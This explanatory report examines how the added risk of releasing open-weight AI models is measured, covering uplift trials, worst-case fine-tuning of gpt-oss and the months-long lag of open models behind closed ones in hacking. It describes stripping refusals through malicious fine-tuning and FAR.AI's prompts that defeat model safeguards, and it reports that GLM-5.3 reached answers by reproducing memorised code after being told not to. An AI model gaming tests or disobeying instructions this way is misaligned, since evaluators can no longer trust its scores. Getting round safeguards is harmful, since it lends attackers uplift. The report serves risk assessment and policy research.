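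Studies of release itself are scarce. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has sections on overall capabilities, hacking, the security of AI agents, and safeguards, but none estimates marginal risk or benefit. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, stated that it had not evaluated the merits of releasing the weights. Its review covered the method for biology, chemistry and hacking. METR was right to keep to that scope, but the question of whether to release the model stayed with OpenAI.

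Security agencies have a reason to run capability tests, because they want to know what a rival's model can do. No agency has the same need to find out whether releasing a model was worthwhile on balance, and that work would take longer and require people who understand law, economics and social science as well as software. There are also several practical obstacles. Money would do much to remove some of them, but others would persist under any budget.

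### Obstacles that money could largely remove

Whoever pays for a reliable estimate of a release's effects can't recover the cost by selling it, because once it is published, every developer, regulator and competitor can use it for free. Economists call such knowledge a public good. Thinking Machines uses the same term for safe open-weight models, and its reasoning applies at least as well to knowledge about them. Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models, and the zeros in their survey are consistent with that.

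Gray Swan and Thinking Machines are partial exceptions. Gray Swan pays for its own public tracker, presumably because the tracker advertises its expertise. Thinking Machines has promised grants for outside safety researchers and invites them to work on Tinker, its platform for training models. Both efforts are welcome, but companies pay most readily for research that also serves their business. A comparison of popular models attracts potential customers and a grant can bring researchers to a platform, but a three-year study of whether a release did harm does neither. Such a study is a public good, the standard case for public funding, and money would address the problem directly.

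Large models are expensive to study, which more funding could also fix. Nvidia (2026) lists eight H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each as the minimum for running Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 23 times as many. Researchers can rent access to a model on someone else's machines, as Agarwal did, but tampering evaluations require retraining the model, which costs much more than asking it questions.

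Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of modifications to open-weight models computationally prohibitive, because the result depends on the training data, the length of training and many other settings, and safeguards that withstand one kind of modification can fail against another. Since one working modification is enough for someone to misuse a model, an evaluator who wants to vouch for it has to try many, then start again with the next release. Bigger budgets would help, and so would better methods, since nobody yet knows which tests are redundant.

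Funding would do less to reduce the career risks. Casper and colleagues describe technical work on safeguards for open models as a high-risk investment with limited reward, because even a good safeguard resists modification only up to a point. A doctoral student might spend two years on a defence and see another group break it a month after publication. This is a realistic fear, because papers that introduce a defence often report that it survived thousands of training examples or more, but defences generally hold up much less well when other people attack them. A funder could pay for the attempt and for a second team to attack the result, so that a failure still produced something useful, but it would find it harder to persuade a hiring committee to value a well-documented failure.

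Research can also lag behind model releases. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only five weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and METR published its review of the gpt-oss method eleven weeks after OpenAI's paper. Academic work usually takes longer, because a team has to win a grant, hire people, run the study and pass peer review. By then the model it studied may be two generations old. Permanent teams with money already in hand would be much quicker, as CAISI was when it took 22 days.

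But late research is less of a problem for open-weight models than for closed ones, because people keep running the copies they have. It can also show how releases tend to turn out, even if it can't help with the decision on the model it describes.

### Obstacles that would remain

Measuring what an open model adds requires a comparison with closed models, which outsiders often can't make. SaferAI tried to run the same hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 as on GLM-5.2, but Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish. A model that refuses is much less useful to an ordinary person with bad intentions than one that answers, so GLM-5.2 may have added more risk than its abilities alone would suggest. But without a completed run on Claude, SaferAI could not use the benchmark to measure how far GLM-5.2 lags behind Claude in ability.

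More funding would not have made Claude answer. The evaluator needs a version without refusals from the developer, or at least permission to work around them. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request, so working around refusals is often feasible. But doing so may break a service's terms, and a cautious university may not let its staff take that risk. Casper and colleagues report that even some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take action against good-faith safety researchers. OpenAI needed no outside permission when it compared gpt-oss with closed models. Developers are therefore well placed to do the most important comparisons, but they also have the clearest stake in the results.

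Nobody keeps a central record of how people use open-weight models, since developers can't see what happens on private machines. Even working out which models descend from which is difficult. Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this for Hugging Face with existing methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and those methods mostly can't handle models made by merging several others. Funding would pay for better tracing tools and for surveys of the people and companies that use these models. Researchers still couldn't see what someone does with a copy on an offline laptop, so some uses, good and bad, will stay hidden.

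Some results are too dangerous to publish in full. For its biology tests, OpenAI assembled tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them with access to a web browser. To repeat the study exactly, another laboratory would need the tasks and preferably the modified model, but sharing these would spread the ability the study was meant to assess. OpenAI instead shared an early draft of its paper with METR and other outside reviewers. This is a reasonable compromise, but most readers then have to trust both the company and the reviewers it selected. Public money could pay for secure facilities where approved researchers repeat such work, though their findings would persuade fewer sceptics than results anybody could check.

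The subject is also politically charged, and more money could make that worse. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Firms on both sides would have reason to fund researchers likely to agree with them.

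Governments have preferences too. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, while other outlets reported that it had left them out of its testing programme. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the programme secretive and argues that it should cover open models. A researcher applying for federal money that month could not have known whether officials would welcome evidence that a release had done harm or evidence that it had done good. If the model were Chinese, officials might have welcomed evidence of harm and ignored evidence of benefit.

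## How can the extra risk of an open release be measured?

To measure the risk that a release adds, researchers compare what happens after it with what would have happened without it, but they can observe only one of the two. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) break this comparison into six steps, to be repeated for each kind of misuse, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. One of their worked examples is sexual images of real people, made from ordinary photographs without consent.

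1. Identify the threat. The analyst states who would misuse a model, how, and with what resources. Here they are mostly individuals or online groups who target public figures and people they know.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one automated service on Telegram had already created more than 100,000.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them.
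4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can adapt an open image model to depict one specific person, and non-experts can then use the adapted version. Several real cases had already occurred.
5. Consider how easily defences can adapt. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading, but websites can remove versions tailored to this purpose.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. In this case the main assumption is that people will go on misusing the models already in circulation, however good the safeguards on future ones.

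Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk of this harm but little risk in the case of tools that search software for security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models to do this, and defenders could run the same searches and fix what they found. The researchers reached this conclusion about security tools in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not shift the balance between attack and defence. Open models are much better at hacking now, so someone would have to repeat the assessment before relying on its result.

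The same group graded seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They said an incomplete study could still be correct, but could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk. Some of the group's 25 members worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but the group's finding on images suggests that the steps can still produce results those organisations would not welcome.

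### Added risk as a sum

The comparison fits into one formula:

ΔR = Σ [P₁(h) − P₀(h)] × S(h)

ΔR is the risk that the release adds in a year. The letter h stands for one harm, such as a particular kind of fraud or attack, and Σ means adding up the results for every harm on the list. P₁(h) is the probability that the harm happens within the year if the developer publishes the weights. P₀(h) is the same probability if the developer keeps the weights private, while everything else people could use stays available. S(h) is the severity of the harm, in a unit such as deaths or dollars.

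Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would cost $10 billion and a release raises its yearly probability from 1% to 1.1%. The release adds 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million a year, in expected harm. For frequent harms, the expected number of cases replaces the probability. A release that leads to 20,000 more frauds a year, at $500 each, also adds $10 million, so an analysis that covers only catastrophes can miss much of the added harm. A term in the sum can also be negative, if the release helps defenders prevent more harm than it helps attackers cause.

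In Kapoor and colleagues' procedure, researchers first identify the threat, which defines h. They then estimate P₀ from existing risks and defences, and P₁ from evidence of added risk, lowering P₁ if defences improve. They also state the uncertainties, which gives each estimate a range.

The probabilities are by far the hardest part to estimate. An attack requires intent, ability and a gap in the defences. Experiments can measure how much a model improves people's ability, but not how many people would attempt an attack or whether access to a cheap, unmonitored model would lead more people to try. Most published research therefore estimates only one component of P₁ − P₀, even when its conclusion is about overall risk.

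### How the baseline changes the answer

P₀ also depends on what people would use instead. In the table below, which uses invented figures, 60 of every 1,000 people who attempt a harmful task succeed with a newly released open-weight model.

| What people would use otherwise | Successes per 1,000 attempts | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 40 more |
| The best earlier open-weight model | 55 | 5 more |
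| A closed model whose safeguards mostly work | 35 | 25 more |
| A closed model whose safeguards the user can get around | 70 | 10 fewer |

These answers are all valid, but they measure different things. The comparison with web search mostly shows how much risk AI in general has added. The comparison with earlier open models shows how much this release adds on the day it comes out. The comparisons with closed models show how much publishing the weights adds beyond selling access, and their results depend heavily on how often closed safeguards fail.

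In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the company's first open-weight model, Beam, answered 61% of the questions correctly on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, reports that a score of 31% would beat the median expert biologist. Beam's score looks alarming compared with the experts', but GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 60.7%. The difference of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful on a 100-question test.

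Reflection AI used other open-weight models as its baseline when it decided to publish Beam, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. Reflection AI rated the added risk as limited in all four categories it tracks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control over the model. This comparison is reasonable for a company deciding about one model at one point in time.

### The worst case for gpt-oss

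In a 2025 study, OpenAI researchers compared the most dangerous versions they could make of the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who gets around its safeguards. This corresponds to the last row of the table above.

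"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs," OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million but can't train such a model from scratch. The study covers biology and hacking but leaves out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's safety policy also tracks, because the researchers thought gpt-oss was nowhere near a worrying level.

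In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the other three. It clearly beat the other open models on a test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, and matched or slightly beat them on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test. None of the models could break into the simulated computer networks without hints.

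OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. The finding contributed to its decision to release the model.

The researchers list several limitations, which could make the added risk look too low or too high. Their specialist training data was small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. But they could not modify the rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated the baseline, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some results had margins of error several points wide. They also measured risk only by test scores, although a model that is cheaper to run or easier to adapt could add risk without scoring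 any higher.

The study is good evidence about what gpt-oss could do compared with rival models. However, the researchers did not estimate how defences would respond or how many people would try to misuse the model, and both estimates are needed to calculate P₁ − P₀. They also said that they were not making a final determination of the model's risk.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach is based on "a moving target" and that the company made the comparison without outside oversight. The open models available for comparison did change during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so the outside comparison with open models includes only DeepSeek.

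### Trials with people

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model. Researchers usually give some participants a model and others only ordinary internet access, set them the same task, and compare the results. This comes closer to measuring the extra risk, P₁ − P₀, than capability tests do, because those test only the model. Teams published several uplift trials in 2026.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on novices who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. Their tasks, which used a harmless virus, stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift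 Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on hacking that AISI commissioned from RAND. Reflection AI ran its own small trial before releasing Beam. It gave half the participants Beam and the other half Kimi K3, and asked them to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous virus that scientists had already reconstructed.

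| Trial | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 | AI against internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology on a computer | 57 | AI against internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues, attack plans | 527 | AI against internet only | Material improvement in radiological plans only |
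| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | 157 | AI against no AI | Mostly no significant effect; on the easiest attack, 18 points more success for novices and 5 for technical participants |
| Reflection AI, laboratory plan | 20 | Beam against Kimi K3 | Median score of zero in both groups; mean of 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

The two trials of novices in biology seem to contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring, so nobody can say how much of the difference in results is due to the laboratory work.

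The laboratory result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but only five people finished without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Outside forecasters also expected too many people to finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% and 27% for the two groups.

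Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The trial is therefore evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Earlier hands-on experiments, including the pilot in Romero-Severson's *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were even smaller or shorter.

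The hacking trial went out of date even faster. Its participants used chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 between September 2025 and January 2026, and almost none completed the harder attacks. RAND published the results in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge from the trial in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions it was given required no real knowledge of hacking.

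CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, so the ability that made the trial obsolete can probably be downloaded by now. But nobody was defending the target systems in RAND's challenges. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be helping defenders, and that tests of attack alone don't measure this.

Safeguards also affect the results of these trials. Half of the RAND participants who had AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed would not lose that time, so the trial may understate how much an open model of the same ability would help. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran with the companies' safety filters turned off, so it is a better guide to an open release.

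The larger trials all compare AI with no AI. They help estimate the first row of the baseline table, but they can't be used to estimate what one more open-weight model adds to those already available. Reflection AI's trial is the only one of the five that compares two open-weight models, and it had only 20 participants. Seventeen of them scored zero, and one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection AI cautioned that the sample was too small for statistical significance, and concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

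That conclusion is probably too strong. The trial had no group with only internet access, so it can't show how much either model helped. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%. The participant who scored 56 also matters more than the median if a single capable person can cause the harm. Beam refuses many more high-risk biology requests than Kimi K3, so if participants used it with its refusals in place, some of its apparent safety advantage may disappear once somebody modifies the weights.

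### Why test scores are not enough

The o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The novices in the laboratory trial had access to o3 and other leading models, but finished no more often than people using the internet alone.

This is partly because tests give models expert questions, while a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. On Zhang and colleagues' problems, the models alone often did better than novices using them. Laboratory work also requires practised manual skills, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

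An attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid detection and get through many stages in a row, and most tests cover only a few of these. Good instructions do not always make a good plan. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, experts judged that 69% of the chemical plans written with AI reached expert-level instruction, but those plans did not improve enough on the ones people wrote with a search engine to meet the study's criteria for material uplift. The results are evidence only about plans, since nobody carried them out.

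Low scores can also mislead. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused to answer, but the modified version scored above the human experts. After Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in radiological plans, Amazon added safety training and updated its moderation system, and a retest came out below the thresholds. Downloaded weights don't include the moderation system, so the retest would be a poor guide to an open release of the same model, even if the added training survived further tampering.

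### When small increases add up

To illustrate how added risks accumulate, suppose a serious attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and ten releases each raise that chance by a tenth of its level at the time. Each release adds less than a quarter of a percentage point, but the yearly chance rises to 1.1% after one release, 1.6% after five and about 2.6% after ten (1% × 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59%). If it stayed there for a decade, the chance of at least one attack in that time would be about 23%, compared with 10% at the original level.

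Evaluators would be unlikely to notice any of these steps. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%, and about 31,000 in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 5.5%. The laboratory trial had 77 people in its larger group. A developer could honestly report no significant added risk ten times in a row while the total risk more than doubled.

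The main reason for using absolute thresholds alongside marginal ones is that a series of releases can reach a dangerous level of risk without any one of them being a clear jump. For this reason, OpenAI's researchers recommended considering absolute risk for open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues propose fixed red lines, with periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend should change the release threshold. In the illustration, a limit of 2% a year would stop the eighth release, which would otherwise raise the risk to 2.14%.

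Someone who prefers a purely marginal test can reply that stopping the eighth release would achieve little. The first seven models are already public, and the risk from them is 1.95% whatever the eighth developer does. Withholding the eighth model avoids 0.19 percentage points of risk and gives up all its benefits, a loss that Kapoor and colleagues say their framework leaves out. If a rival publishes a similar model a month later, withholding the eighth avoids almost no risk.

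The increases also don't necessarily compound. Kapoor and colleagues stress that defences adapt, sometimes with the help of open models. If better defences cut the risk by a tenth after each release, it would be about 0.9% after ten releases, slightly below its starting level.

This reply is persuasive for a single company whose competitors will publish anyway. It is much less persuasive for a government, which can influence many developers at once, or when applied to the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, since that model has no equally capable predecessor. Defences also improve at different speeds. A company can patch its software in days, but stockpiling a vaccine takes far longer. Tse and colleagues allow for this by making the threshold depend on how much harm a society can absorb, so the same model could exceed the threshold one year and fall below it later.

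Absolute thresholds are also hard to apply in practice because they depend on the underlying rate of attacks. A trial can estimate how much a model multiplies people's chances of success, but that rate has to come from elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues derived some of their thresholds from how often known attempts at such attacks had succeeded. Any such estimate is rough for events this rare.

Evaluators could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing each release with a fixed reference point as well as with its immediate predecessor. In the illustration, the tenth release would look 10% worse than the ninth and about 160% worse than the starting point, and evaluators could calculate both figures without knowing the original rate. Open-weight models suit this method well because an evaluator in 2030 will still be able to run GLM-5.2.

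## How soon do open models match closed ones?

Open-weight models have so far taken some months to match the abilities of the best closed models. Most published estimates put this lag at three to eight months for the leading open models of 2026. NTIA called the lag the "policymaking runway", and defenders can also use the time to prepare.

Hacking is the best example so far of an open model matching a closed one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, and gave it only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By the end of the summer anyone could download GLM-5.3, which the paper describes as having similarly strong abilities.

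Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, doubted that those months mattered much. He argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. At the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he still largely held that view but was "nervous" about it. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3's release. But defenders had been fixing flaws for months by then, so a quiet September is weak evidence about what a leak in April would have done.

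### Counting the months

Evaluators usually turn test scores into months by looking for an older closed model that did equally well. If an open model comes out on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high, then:

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was further from the best closed model than "3.4 months behind" might suggest. An open model's lag also grows every week until a better one replaces it.

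For a lawmaker, it makes more sense to count forward, from the day a closed model shows an ability to the day an open one matches it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, counts this way. However, the lag can't be known until the match happens. Several closed models in AISI's charts had no open equivalent yet, and an average that leaves such models out will tend to understate the lag.

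The length of the lag also depends on the start date used. Developers have a model before they announce it, so a government with early access has more time before open models catch up. The 30 days allowed under the June executive order would add about a quarter to a four-month lag.

### AISI's hacking tests

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first public analysis of how far open models lag behind closed ones, which covered only hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways and looked for older closed models with similar results.

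One set of 70 short tasks tested specific security skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight required at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

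The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when new.

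AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag applies to GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's lag on the network attack was longer. AISI compares this estimate with a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing is plausible, but AISI measured the earlier gap in internal tests, so outsiders cannot easily check it. AISI also treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

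AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its setup to get the best out of them. An attacker with the weights could do that, and could also train the model further. The open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which helps if the model's failures are partly random but not if it always gets stuck in the same place.

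Safeguards barely affected the open models' results. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI asked again. The write-up gives no details of the safeguards on the closed models.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking. To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

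p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which means a model 400 points stronger would solve the same task about 91% of the time. This method can compare models even if they took different sets of tests.

By this method, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in overall ability, matching GPT-5.2, but only four months behind in hacking, matching Opus 4.6.

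For these comparisons, CAISI switched off the filters that normally screen requests to Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters. It left every model's trained refusals in place. This is the right way to compare ability, but the public gets the closed models with their filters on.

UK AISI and CAISI used the same approach when they jointly tested Kimi K3, with filters off for the American models. They ran two tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

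| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access.

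They did not convert the gap into months, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. But Kimi K3 had clearly not matched the jump that closed models made in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI had warned that its 4-to-7-month estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have been trained on the answers of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers could catch up in general ability and still lag in hacking. That would explain the result, although GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, was much better at hacking only weeks later.

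### Estimates since August

In an assessment of hacking ability published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

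Anthropic's figures also suggest a short lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance. On a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4% of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded at none. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the result, but CAISI reached a similar conclusion.

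Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates a longer lag. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's index of hacking tests matches that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a four-month lag would put it level with the closed models of April, when Mythos Preview arrived, while a lag of six or seven months would put it level with those of January or February. The two estimates therefore seem to disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with April's jump.

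Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in other tests, GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. If it did the same on public tests built from known flaws, its scores there would overstate how well it handles new flaws.

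Closed models have meanwhile improved again. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

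GPT-6 Astra was available to testers by October 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one would match it between about February and May 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and a jump in capability could take longer to copy than steady progress.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the overall lag are mostly shorter than those for hacking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from the three months Epoch AI measured in October 2025. The table compares the 2026 estimates.

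| Who measured | Open model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January | General | 4 on average |

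The first five rows all describe one model, so most of the variation there must come from how people measure.

Open models tend to lag further behind on longer tasks. UK AISI's trends report put the lag at four months on the Artificial Analysis index but at up to eight on METR's tests, which measure the length of task a model can complete half the time. AISI suggested that developers who are behind may train harder for the popular tests, or that open models may struggle more with work that takes many steps. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 fits the second explanation, but AISI says it cannot tell whether such stalls come from weak hacking skills or weak planning.

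The gap between open and closed models can look smaller on public tests than on unpublished ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software, CAISI gave the open model GLM-5.2 75% and the closed model GPT-5.5 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics contest they scored 98.6% and 100%, too close to the maximum for the test to reveal much of a gap.

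*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

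The lag also varies between areas of general ability. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The estimated gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, Opus 4.8 at 38% and Mythos Preview at 57%. Whether GLM-5.2 looks close to the frontier depends partly on whether the frontier includes Mythos Preview, which most people could not use. Because closed models improve in jumps, a few points on a test can move the matching date by months. Scores do vary by that much, as GLM-5.2 got 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on the same test.

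Defenders should probably plan around the shorter estimates, because a company that expects seven months and has only four is in much more trouble than one that prepares too early.

### Biology and other gaps

None of these assessments estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models did, which doesn't show that it knows more biology.

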